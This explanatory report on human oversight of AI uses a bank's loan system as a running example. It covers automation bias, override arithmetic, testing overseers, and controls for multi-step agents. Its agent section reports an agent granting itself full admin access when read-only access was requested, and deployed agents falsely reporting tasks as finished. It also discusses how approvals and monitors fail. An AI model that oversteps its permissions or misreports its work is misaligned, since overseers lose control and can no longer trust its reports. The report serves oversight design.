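Whether it did is uncertain, because this was an observational study. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, and age and sex both affect how often adenomas occur. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences between the patients may have contributed. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. Budzyń and colleagues warn about such distortions and call for further research. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

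Even if the AI was the cause, three months are too short to tell whether the doctors had lost some of their skill at spotting adenomas or had got used to waiting for a mark on the screen. A doctor who has lost skill needs practice, while one who has only become less attentive may need a reminder that the AI is off. Reviewing a few files each week without the score should help the bank's officers with both problems, though the colonoscopy study did not test this.

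### Do explanations and confidence displays help?

Developers often try to improve oversight by adding explanations or confidence levels to a system's output. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis found that people improved more with AI that gave explanations, but it measured improvement against people working alone. An officer who gets explanations can therefore do better than she would alone but still do worse than the system would by itself.

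*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Its re-analysis of the 74 papers from 2024 found that a typical experiment was one session of 30 cases with no practice. Participants usually did not learn the right answer after each case, so they could not find out when the AI's reasons were worth believing.

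When people received both explanations and feedback on the right answers, people and AI together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse (g = −0.31). The difference of about 0.6 is large for this field. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. But only 24 measured effects came from experiments that offered both explanations and feedback, and the positive estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no benefit. No experiment had given feedback to one group and withheld it from another, so the studies with feedback may also have differed in other ways.

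The JRC's experiment fits this account. Its AI showed participants how each characteristic affected the grade, including that being a man raised it, but these explanations did not prevent discrimination. Participants never learned how the applicants they chose had performed.

### Training with known outcomes

If Berger and colleagues are right, training should let officers discover where the system fails, not just lecture them on automation bias. In three experiments for which the researchers had data on every case, participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was better than they were if they received useful signals about its performance.

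New loans provide such signals too slowly, so the bank could train officers on old files. An officer would decide on a loan application from five years ago, then see the score with its reasons, and then learn whether the borrower had repaid. After 100 files, she might know that the score is reliable for salaried employees but underrates people returning from parental leave. But an officer trained only on approved loans learns more about bad approvals than about bad rejections.

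Experience at work may also help. At Jobindex, the lists that recruiters made with the AI's help became more balanced over the 27 months, although nobody retrained the model. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have learned the model's strengths and weaknesses, but they have no direct evidence of this.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

The bank could also hide the score until an officer has noted a first opinion. Budzyń and colleagues mention "cognitive forcing" techniques, which make people think before they accept an output, as a topic for future research on doctors. There is better evidence for a related method, which uses a statistical formula to combine independent judgements from people and AI. Berger and colleagues note that this reliably outperforms either alone.

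The benefit comes from the files on which the officer and the system disagree, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the officer is right on 80% of files and the system on 85%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on the right answer in 68% of cases (0.80 × 0.85), agree on the wrong one in 3% (0.20 × 0.15), and disagree in the other 29%. If the bank always follows the system when they disagree, 85% of its decisions are right, the same as without the officer. If it sends the disputed files to a second officer who is also right on 80% of them, the share of right decisions rises to 68 + 0.80 × 29, or about 91%.

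For the 150 applications that go to staff, this would mean about 44 extra reviews and 15 hours of work per 1,000 applications. The real improvement would be smaller, because a confusing file is likely to mislead both officers and the system. The method also works only if the first opinion is independent. If officers learned to guess the score from the applicant's income and recorded their guess, the bank would pay for the extra work without getting an independent opinion.

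The Danish results suggest that it matters less than expected whether people see an AI's recommendations before or after judging for themselves. Recruiters who saw the recommendations first later found a more balanced set of candidates on their own than recruiters who skipped the list. Because the recruiters chose when to use the AI, this does not refute the case for judging first, but it shows that seeing a recommendation early need not ruin a person's judgement.

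### Accountability and a better division of work

The evidence that making people answerable for their decisions helps them catch errors is weak. The JRC paid participants in its experiment according to their results, but they still passed over advice that would have earned them more. Since every participant had this incentive, the experiment cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. The JRC's report recommends that overseers be able to explain their overrides and see data on their own performance and biases. This seems more useful than a general threat of blame, because an officer who learns that 12 of her last 20 overrides were wrong has something specific to change.

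Dividing the work differently may help more than improving the final check. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. In only three experiments, people and AI did separate parts of the task. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the difference could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was again associated with better joint results, and this time the link was statistically significant, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might explain it.

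The bank already divides applications between the system and its officers, but both do the same job on the ones they receive. If it divided the tasks instead, the system might calculate the risk from income and debts, while the officer would judge only what the model could not, such as whether a letter from an employer makes next year's income more certain. A fixed rule would then combine their results, so the officer would no longer have to decide whether she or the system was better at calculating the risk.

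### When the system is more accurate than its overseer

Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that how well people and AI performed together depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in their analysis used the same procedure for different tasks. In recognising fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

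An overseer who is less accurate than the system can still improve its results, however, if she intervenes in the right cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the accuracy with overrides is

a + (1 − a) × c − a × f

where a is the system's accuracy, c is the share of its wrong decisions that the overseer corrects, and f is the share of its right decisions that she overturns. Overriding helps if (1 − a) × c is greater than a × f. Put more simply, more than half of the overrides must be right.

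Suppose the system decides 1,000 applications and gets 95% of them right. An officer corrects 60% of its 50 errors and overturns 2% of its 950 correct decisions. She fixes 30 errors and introduces 19, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96.1%. If she overturned 4% of the correct decisions, she would introduce 38 errors, and accuracy would fall to 94.2%.

Now the vendor improves the model to 99% accuracy. The officer still corrects 60% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct decisions, but 1,000 decisions now contain only 10 errors. She fixes six and spoils about 20, so accuracy drops to 97.6%. Her overrides, which raised accuracy with the old model, now lower it. The bank would have to reconsider its guidance on overrides after every major improvement to the system.

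The threshold of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Suppose the bank earns €1,000 on a loan that a customer repays and loses €6,000 on one that defaults. The bank then gains on average from overturning a rejection only if the applicant is at least 86% likely to repay (6,000 / 7,000). If the bank also counts the harm a wrongful rejection does to the applicant, and values it at €2,000, the threshold falls to 67% (6,000 / 9,000). An officer needs to know which calculation her employer wants her to use.

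Her overrides are most likely to be right when she has information the model lacks, such as that a scanner misread a payslip or that an applicant has returned to full-time work. A general feeling that the applicant is reliable is weaker evidence. The JRC's volunteers were confident in their judgement of individual cases, but in the experiment such judgements partly reflected preferences for a certain gender or nationality.

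The AI Act does not let the bank abolish overrides even where its officers' record is poor, and applicants may have a right to human review even if it slightly lowers accuracy. But the bank can ask officers to record any information they used that the system lacked, and have a colleague review overrides where they record none. It can later judge an officer's decision to overturn a rejection by whether the borrower repays, but it never finds out whether she was right to overturn an approval, because no loan is made.

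## Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Loan officers can make worse decisions than a bank's automated system would make alone, yet the law requires their oversight, and applicants may trust the system more because of it. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, considers this combination dangerous. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, fourteen emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

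Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all these rules, which is that people can reliably oversee an algorithm. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In several parts of the United States, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

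The evidence is more mixed than the conclusion. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, and the Danish recruiters improved on their system's lists. But oversight fails often enough that an organisation should not assume it works.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

If overseers cannot do what a rule requires, the rule may do harm by making a poor system look safe. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, as long as the judges used their own discretion. It also upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score is pointless unless it changes some sentences, and changing them raises the concerns about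 errors and fair procedure that had troubled the court.

This criticism applies more to the reasoning about the individual sentence than to the general rule, since a score can influence a judge without determining the result. Still, the court relied on judges' discretion without good evidence that judges can tell when the score is wrong.

Green similarly argues that if an algorithm is so unreliable that staff often have to override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS checklist applies much the same rule before launch.

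Oversight rules can also shift the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, with the chief calling it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to introduce such a system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

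*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made mistakes, but others had designed the control room, and the managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged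 pipe.

A few famous accidents illustrate the warning signs of moral crumple zones, but they can't establish how common these zones are. If a loan officer has eight minutes for each file and a screen that hides the original payslip, the bank should not blame her alone for a missed error.

Companies may also mention a human to make a system sound safer than it is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare this to greenwashing, in which a firm exaggerates how environmentally friendly its products are. They argue that the word "loop" helps to mislead people. In everyday speech, someone "in the loop" receives information and usually doesn't have to act on it, whereas in a robot's control loop, sensor readings lead to instructions that go back to the machine. A supervisor who gets a daily email about rejections is in the loop only in the everyday sense, but a company could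 still advertise the system as having a human in the loop.

Wilson and colleagues recommend that anyone who sees the phrase "human in the loop" ask whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence there is for that effect. They suspect humanwashing wherever a person involved in decisions has no evident effect. That goes a little far, because the effect may be real but unmeasured. They would also drop the loop metaphor for most decision systems, although a strict definition, such as Baum and Laux's causal test, removes much of the ambiguity.

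### What an institution would have to prove

Green wants public agencies to prove that human oversight works instead of presuming that it does. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to answer two questions in a public report.

The first question is whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because better accuracy would not make them just. For other uses, the answer depends on how reliable the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision requires. If the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, it can decide most cases under human supervision. People should decide alone if the algorithm is unreliable and the decision needs much discretion. In mixed cases, they should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

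Estimating whether someone will repay a loan is mostly prediction, so under Green's scheme a reliable model could make most of those estimates. Judging whether an applicant deserves leniency after a family illness needs more discretion.

The second question is how people and the algorithm should work together. Developers would first run quick experiments with ordinary volunteers to find where this collaboration fails and to try remedies. They would then test the most promising remedies with the professionals who will use the system. The agency may go ahead only if these tests show that people can oversee the algorithm and that their decisions improve. After launch, it must keep collecting data, for instance to check whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

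The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the city council's permission before they use surveillance technology. This step does not transfer easily to a private bank, which does not answer to a city council. But a bank could still meet the demand for evidence by testing its officers before launch and showing the results to its board and supervisor.

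### Replies to Green

Human oversight is also meant to give applicants a hearing, which an accuracy test cannot measure. Green accepts that some decisions require human judgement, but doubts that a right to a later review protects people well, because they have to request it after the harm is done and many don't know how. This is a good reason to make reviews easier to obtain, but not to abolish them. Giving a hearing to those who complain also does not justify using a faulty model on everyone else. Human oversight need not be perfect to be worth having. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, calls it a necessary safeguard while criticising the AI Act's assumptions about human judgement and about what overseers can know.

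The legal scholar Johann Laux answers that better institutions can repair much of what Green criticises. He borrows an idea from democratic theory, institutionalised distrust. Citizens can trust a democratic government partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers assume that officials may abuse their positions. Laux would organise oversight in the same way, on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He proposes six principles, shown here with examples from lending:

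- **Justification:** the bank gives reasons and evidence for using the system and for the way it oversees it.
- **Periodical mandates:** an outside auditor serves for a limited time, so that it does not go easy on the bank to win the next contract.
- **Collective decisions:** a group decides difficult cases, so that one biased member matters less.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** no single body controls the whole process, and auditors check the officers' work.
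- **Justiciability and accountability:** applicants can appeal or go to court if oversight fails.
- **Transparency:** the bank publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

The principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who leaves after three years takes her knowledge of the bank's model with her. Groups can also amplify their members' errors, and Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much from combining their judgements.

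Laux judges that the principles address bad incentives more reliably than a lack of competence. This limits the reply, because an honest officer with no bonus at stake may still fail to recognise a wrong score. Laux also supports testing overseers' performance, so he and Green disagree more about how much to expect from human oversight than about the need for evidence.

### The Dagstuhl framework

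To test oversight, an organisation has to know who is supposed to do what. Researchers in computing, psychology, law, philosophy and other fields discussed this in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. That meeting led to the framework that Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026.

Under its definition, oversight must be deliberate and should reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an adequate level. Overseers intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law requires it. Several people, departments or organisations may share the work.

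The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. The task layer consists of the work, the AI system, any people who use it, and the rules and resources around them. The oversight layer has its own task, staff and organisation, and usually its own software. At the bank, an officer who uses the score to decide a referred application works in the task layer. If she then reports that the score underrates people returning from parental leave, she acts as an overseer. Baum and Laux are more sceptical about combining these roles.

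Oversight itself may need several layers:

- In **real-time oversight**, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm, as when a supervisor holds back a rejection letter.
- **Systemic oversight** looks for patterns across many cases and changes the model, the staff's work or the organisation. An analyst might discover that the model has drifted and have it retrained.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer might suspend automatic rejections after several credible complaints of discrimination.

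Each layer can alert the others, which matters because the person who notices a problem often cannot solve it.

At every layer, overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, then observe the effect. To monitor successfully, they must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a measure that is practical in the situation.

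The framework's three goals (handover, error detection and synergy) each need a different test. The table shows one way to match tests to goals.

| Goal | What it requires | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Handover: people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits | Overseers who understand the situation well enough to take control safely | A takeover drill |
| Error detection: people find and correct wrong outputs | Errors that a person can recognise, capable overseers and an override that works | Planted errors |
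| Synergy: people and the system together do better than either alone | Overseers who correct errors but leave sound outputs alone | A comparison with the system alone and with people alone |

A bank that says its oversight works should state which goal the oversight meets. Officers who can run the lending business during a breakdown meet the goal of handover, but they may still miss most of the wrong scores on an ordinary day.

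### Filling in the template

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a documentation template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system rates applicants from their recorded interviews. The table summarizes the completed template.

| Part of the template | Entry for the hiring system |
|---|---|
| Task | Assess how well applicants fit a job, without underrating individuals or groups |
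| AI system | Transcribes the interview and rates the applicant's fit from 0 to 100%; less reliable with poor audio, especially if the applicant's first language is not English |
| People and organisation | A hiring manager decides whom to invite, may ignore the rating, and is expected to work quickly |
| Oversight goals | Check whether the rating is adequate for each applicant, whether the system works across groups, and whether it discriminates |
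| Oversight tools | Warnings about poor audio and transcription errors; a dashboard with fairness measures |
| Overseers | The hiring manager in real time, a technician for systemic oversight, and compliance officers |
| Decision | All use their training and their own discretion |
| Intervention | The manager assesses the applicant independently; the technician or a compliance officer can stop the rating system |

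Writing this down makes weaknesses visible. The hiring manager has to finish quickly and also check whether each rating can be trusted, so the two duties compete for time. Gaube and colleagues report that the exercise also revealed a risk that two people formally in charge of oversight would each leave a problem to the other.

The completed form still does not specify how many transcription errors make a rating unusable, or how large a difference between groups should lead the technician to stop the system. The template has a space for measurable results of oversight, but the hiring example contains none. The compliance officers judge only the problems that others report to them. If the company does not record applicants' first language, the dashboard cannot compare ratings by it, and the officers may never hear about a biased transcription.

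A bank could make its own version more useful by adding numbers, which would give it a rule to test. For example, it might require the supervisor to stop automatic rejections if a second officer would have approved more than ten of 100 sampled cases.

### Testing the controls and the people

A completed template can show who is responsible, but not whether that person succeeds. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) makes this distinction between controls, which establish accountability and traceability, and testing, which provides empirical evidence. It treats them as complementary, since a test result is of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on it.

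ISO/IEC's specification on controllability, TS 8200, calls for verification and validation and includes sample documents for recording the results of each. In the usual engineering sense, verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose in practice.

TS 8200 lists functional and non-functional testing as forms of verification. A functional test at the bank would check whether the supervisor's switch stops the rejection letters. A non-functional test might check how quickly it does so when 1,000 letters are waiting, or whether it still works after the scoring program has crashed. Validation would require real supervisors to use the switch in a realistic situation and prevent the harm. TS 8200 also lists retrospective validation, for which the bank could examine interventions from the past six months. This review is worth repeating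 because staff and models change. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms shifted over time.

Planting errors in test files shows how many wrong outputs overseers catch. The errors should include obvious ones, such as a misread payslip, and plausible ones, such as a score that ignores a return to full-time work. The files also need many correct decisions, because an officer who rejects every score would catch all the planted errors.

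The number of errors determines how precisely the bank can measure the share that officers catch. If officers catch 18 of 30, the measured rate is 60%, but by chance it could plausibly differ from a true rate anywhere between about 42% and 75%. With 180 of 300, the range narrows to between 54% and 65%. The share of scores that are wrong also matters, because officers who expect one wrong score in five will probably search harder than they would at work, where perhaps one in 50 is wrong.

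To avoid this effect, the bank could slip files from invented applicants into the normal queue. No real applicant would receive a wrong decision, but Spain's AI supervisor limits planted errors to test environments, and this practice would go beyond them. The bank should tell officers in advance that such files exist, and use the results to improve the process rather than punish individuals.

In a **takeover drill**, the bank simulates a fault and times each step until the intervention takes effect. Some drills should come without warning and outside office hours, when the usual expert is away. A drill counts as a failure if a simulated rejection letter goes out, even if the supervisor found the fault. A supervisor who fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten drills in about one of every 18 series, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than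 one takeover in 20 fails, the bank would need 59 successes in a row. Few banks will run that many full drills, so banks should also test single steps, such as reaching the person on call.

### Comparing the results with the system alone

To find out whether oversight improves decisions, the bank has to record what the system would have decided and compare it with the final result. Suppose the system makes 10,000 loan decisions, of which 500 are wrong. A program selects 2,000 doubtful decisions for review, including 300 of the wrong ones. The officers correct 60% of those errors but also overturn 5% of the 1,700 correct decisions they review.

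| | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| System alone | 500 |
| Errors that officers correct (60% of 300) | −180 |
| Correct decisions that officers overturn (5% of 1,700) | +85 |
| **System with oversight** | **405** |

Oversight reduces the number of errors by 95, or 19%. Reporting only the 60% catch rate would make it look far more effective. The gain disappears if officers overturn about 10.6% (180 / 1,700) of the correct decisions they review.

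Even perfect officers could not get below 200 errors, because 200 are in files they never see. The selection of cases therefore matters as much as the officers' skill. If the bank chose the 2,000 files at random, only about 100 of them would contain errors. With the same skill as before, the officers would correct 60 of those errors but overturn 95 sound decisions, raising the total from 500 to 535.

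By the same calculation, raising the catch rate from 60% to 70% would remove another 30 errors, and halving the share of correct decisions that officers overturn, from 5% to 2.5%, would prevent about 42. Training that only urges officers to be more suspicious could increase total errors, because they might also overturn more correct decisions.

In practice, the bank would not have a list of the 500 errors. It could ask a panel of experienced officers to decide a random sample of both reviewed and unreviewed files without seeing the score or the earlier decision. If the panel found ten errors in 400 unreviewed files, the best estimate for all 8,000 would be 200, but anything from about 110 to 360 would be plausible. The bank should publish that range with the result.

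To establish synergy, the bank would also need to know how well its officers decide without the score, so some of them should work through the same files alone. If they made only 350 errors in the 10,000 cases, the combination, with 405 errors, would be less accurate than the officers alone, though far cheaper.

Such measurements could also ease the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier see in the AI Act's rule on automation bias. A record showing that officers missed 80% of planted errors and that the bank changed nothing would be easier to judge than anyone's state of mind.

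### What the error count leaves out

An error count gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose all 180 corrections turn wrongful rejections into loans that borrowers repay, and all 85 new errors turn sound rejections into loans that default. If the bank earns €1,000 on a repaid loan and loses €6,000 on a default, as in the earlier example, it gains €180,000 and loses €510,000, a net loss of €330,000. If it also values each wrongful rejection it prevents at €2,000, the overall result is a gain of €30,000. The same oversight looks like a clear success by error count, a failure by the bank's profits, and roughly break-even when the value of preventing wrongful rejections is included. The last figure still leaves out the harm to the 85 people who cannot repay.

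Errors can also rise for one group while the total falls. Suppose 40 of the original 500 errors concern nurses on temporary contracts. If officers corrected ten of these errors but wrongly overturned 25 approvals in the same group, the nurses would face 55 errors instead of 40, even though the bank's total fell by 19%. The bank therefore needs separate results for different groups, with enough cases in each to tell a pattern from chance.

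There are some errors that neither the overseers nor the people who test them can recognise. Testers can plant only errors they have thought of. If the panel shares the loan officers' belief that freelancers are a poor risk, it will count wrongful rejections of freelancers as correct. Repayment data do not reveal these mistakes, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

The bank could find some of these errors by lending to a random sample of people it would normally reject. If it did this for 100 applicants and 70 repaid, it would lose €110,000, and 30 people would have debts they could not manage. Limiting the experiment to small loans and applicants just below the cut-off would reduce both harms, but the bank would learn little about people with very low scores.

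Fairness has to be defined before it can be measured. Laux warns that people must first agree on what a good result is, and that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about it. Two careful panels could agree that a payslip shows €3,200 but disagree on whether a bank should overlook a year of low income due to parental leave, because that is partly a question of values.

The bank needs another test to find out whether applicants get a real hearing. It could follow 30 requests for review and record how long each took, whether the officer considered the applicant's new information, and whether that officer could have changed the result without asking anyone else. An applicant could also test this herself by asking why she was rejected and seeing whether anyone who answers can reopen her file.

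## Overseeing AI agents that act in many steps

The bank's loan system turns an application into a score, and staff can check that one output. An AI agent pursues a goal by breaking it into smaller tasks, choosing tools such as a database or an email account, and using the result of each step to select the next. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, describe this as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act.

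Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with an agent. The agent reads an application, finds that a payslip is missing and emails the applicant. It then queries the credit register and the land register, calculates the score, and prepares a decision and a letter. If each application takes 40 steps, 1,000 applications a week produce 40,000 actions. At 30 seconds per action, officers would need 333 hours a week to approve them all, as long as they would take to decide every application themselves.

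Checking only the final decision takes less work, but the officer then judges a file that the agent put together. If the agent overlooked a letter about parental leave, the file would look complete without it. Mistakes also accumulate over many steps. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and mistakes are unrelated, about 18% of applications contain at least one mistake.

Some harm comes only from the combination of steps. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The bank's agent might similarly keep asking freelancers for one more document. If each request adds four days, a freelancer who gets five requests waits almost three weeks and may give up. The bank would record no rejection,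 so an alert for unusual rejection rates would not go off.

Agents also act faster than people read. An email can go out a second after the agent writes it, so nobody can stop it in time unless the bank builds in a delay.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper's five levels therefore describe what the user does. The lending examples were added for this report.

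| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | What the user can do | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Control the whole process | An officer tells the agent to fetch a register entry |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time | The agent collects documents while the officer phones the employer |
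| 3. Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and request changes | The agent asks how to treat a year of parental leave |
| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential step | Approve or refuse, and specify beforehand which steps need approval | The agent presents a finished rejection for confirmation |
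| 5. Observer | The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The officer watches a list of decisions |

The agent asks the user for input as a consultant at Level 3, while the decision is still open, but at Level 4 the user is an approver who can only accept or refuse a finished proposal. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve without thinking.

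Other scales rate the system. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses one that runs from no autonomy to full autonomy in all conditions, much like the scale for self-driving cars. *Defining AI Agents* describes another, by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy rises with the system's general capabilities. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a choice developers can make separately from capability, so a better model is not in itself a reason to move up a level. The bank could restrict a highly capable agent to fetching documents on request, and let a simple program do calculations all night unsupervised.

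*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But risk also depends on the agent's tools. A level 5 agent that can only use a calculator is less dangerous than a level 2 agent that can make payments. Feng and colleagues also point out that an agent that needs a single approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that needs none, since the user can just agree.

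One proposal is for an outside body to issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool would require renewing the certificate. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it without help, then increase a user's involvement until it succeeded at enough tasks. But an agent that stops because its developers require consent could get the same level as one that stops because it is incompetent, although only the first is under deliberate control.

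Level 5 is a poor fit for lending because Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers can override or reverse an individual output, and an off-switch for the whole agent does not let them do that. The bank would have to give its officers another way to correct a decision.

### The working parts of oversight

Instead of choosing one level for the whole process, the bank can set a different control for each kind of step.

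| What the agent wants to do | Control |
|---|---|
| Query a register | No approval, but at most €20 in fees per application |
| Ask the applicant for a document | No approval for the first two requests; after that, an officer takes over |
| Send a rejection | The mailing program waits 24 hours, and a supervisor can stop the letter |
| Conclude a loan contract | The contract program waits a day, and an officer must confirm loans above €50,000 |
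| Send data to an unknown recipient | The network blocks it |
| Change the cut-offs, its own permissions or the logs | The agent has no access |

**Permissions** should come from software outside the agent, so that they hold even when the agent makes a mistake. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an employee who asked the AI company's programming agent, Claude Code, to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and an automated check caught the mismatch. At the bank, an agent with read-only access to customer records could not alter one, whatever instructions it received. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, isolating an agent's tools is safe, but someone has to configure each new capability.

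Requests for approval should be rare enough that people read them, and should concern steps that are consequential or hard to undo. Feng and colleagues doubt that an agent can reliably recognise such steps, so the bank should list them in advance. A list by type of action can still miss some of them. Sending an email is usually harmless, but an applicant's tax return emailed to the wrong address can't be recalled, so the bank also has to check the recipient.

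Spending and time limits contain the damage from failures that nobody foresaw, although they don't identify the cause. Suppose a register charges €2 per query and a faulty agent repeats the same query every second. It would spend €7,200 in an hour, but a €20 limit would stop it after ten queries. A time limit could pass any file to an officer once the agent has worked on it for an hour.

**Logs** have to include records the agent did not write. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others in which some deployed agents reported finishing a task they had not finished. If the bank's agent notes that it emailed an employer, the mail server should have a copy of the message. Logs of the agent's reasoning are less certain, since the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

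A supervisor should be able to interrupt one file, one type of action or the whole agent. The off-switch game models whether an agent has a reason to accept being stopped, but the bank's switch should work without the agent's cooperation. Interrupting an agent halfway through a task can leave, for example, a signed contract with no payment order, so the bank needs defined points at which an officer can take over the work.

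Finally, officers can review samples. Reading 20 complete histories a week, from the first query to the letter, would take about seven hours at 30 seconds per step. That is manageable, but a fault that affects one file in 100 would turn up in only about 18% of such samples. The bank should also compare totals, such as the number of document requests and the waiting time for each occupation, which would reveal the freelancers' delays.

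### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people use agents the most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for new users.

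Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt. People also interrupted for many reasons other than danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate does not measure how many harmful actions users caught.

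Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). An AI model made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The company also could not see any review outside its own service.

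The 0.8% figure would not apply to the bank. Each application ends in a letter that affects someone's life, so at least 1,000 of the 40,000 weekly actions, or 2.5%, are consequential.

Later data from Anthropic raise more doubts about approvals. Users of Claude Code accepted 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Even so, a plan gives them more to judge than a single command does.

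Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including all but six of those that testers refused, so combining the two would have stopped only 943.

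These figures come from a company that was making the automated check its default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it. The check still let through 116 dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval.

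A similar check could relieve the bank's officers, but it would not replace them in law, because Article 14 requires oversight by people.

Reviewers of finished work may become less attentive too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people did not rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

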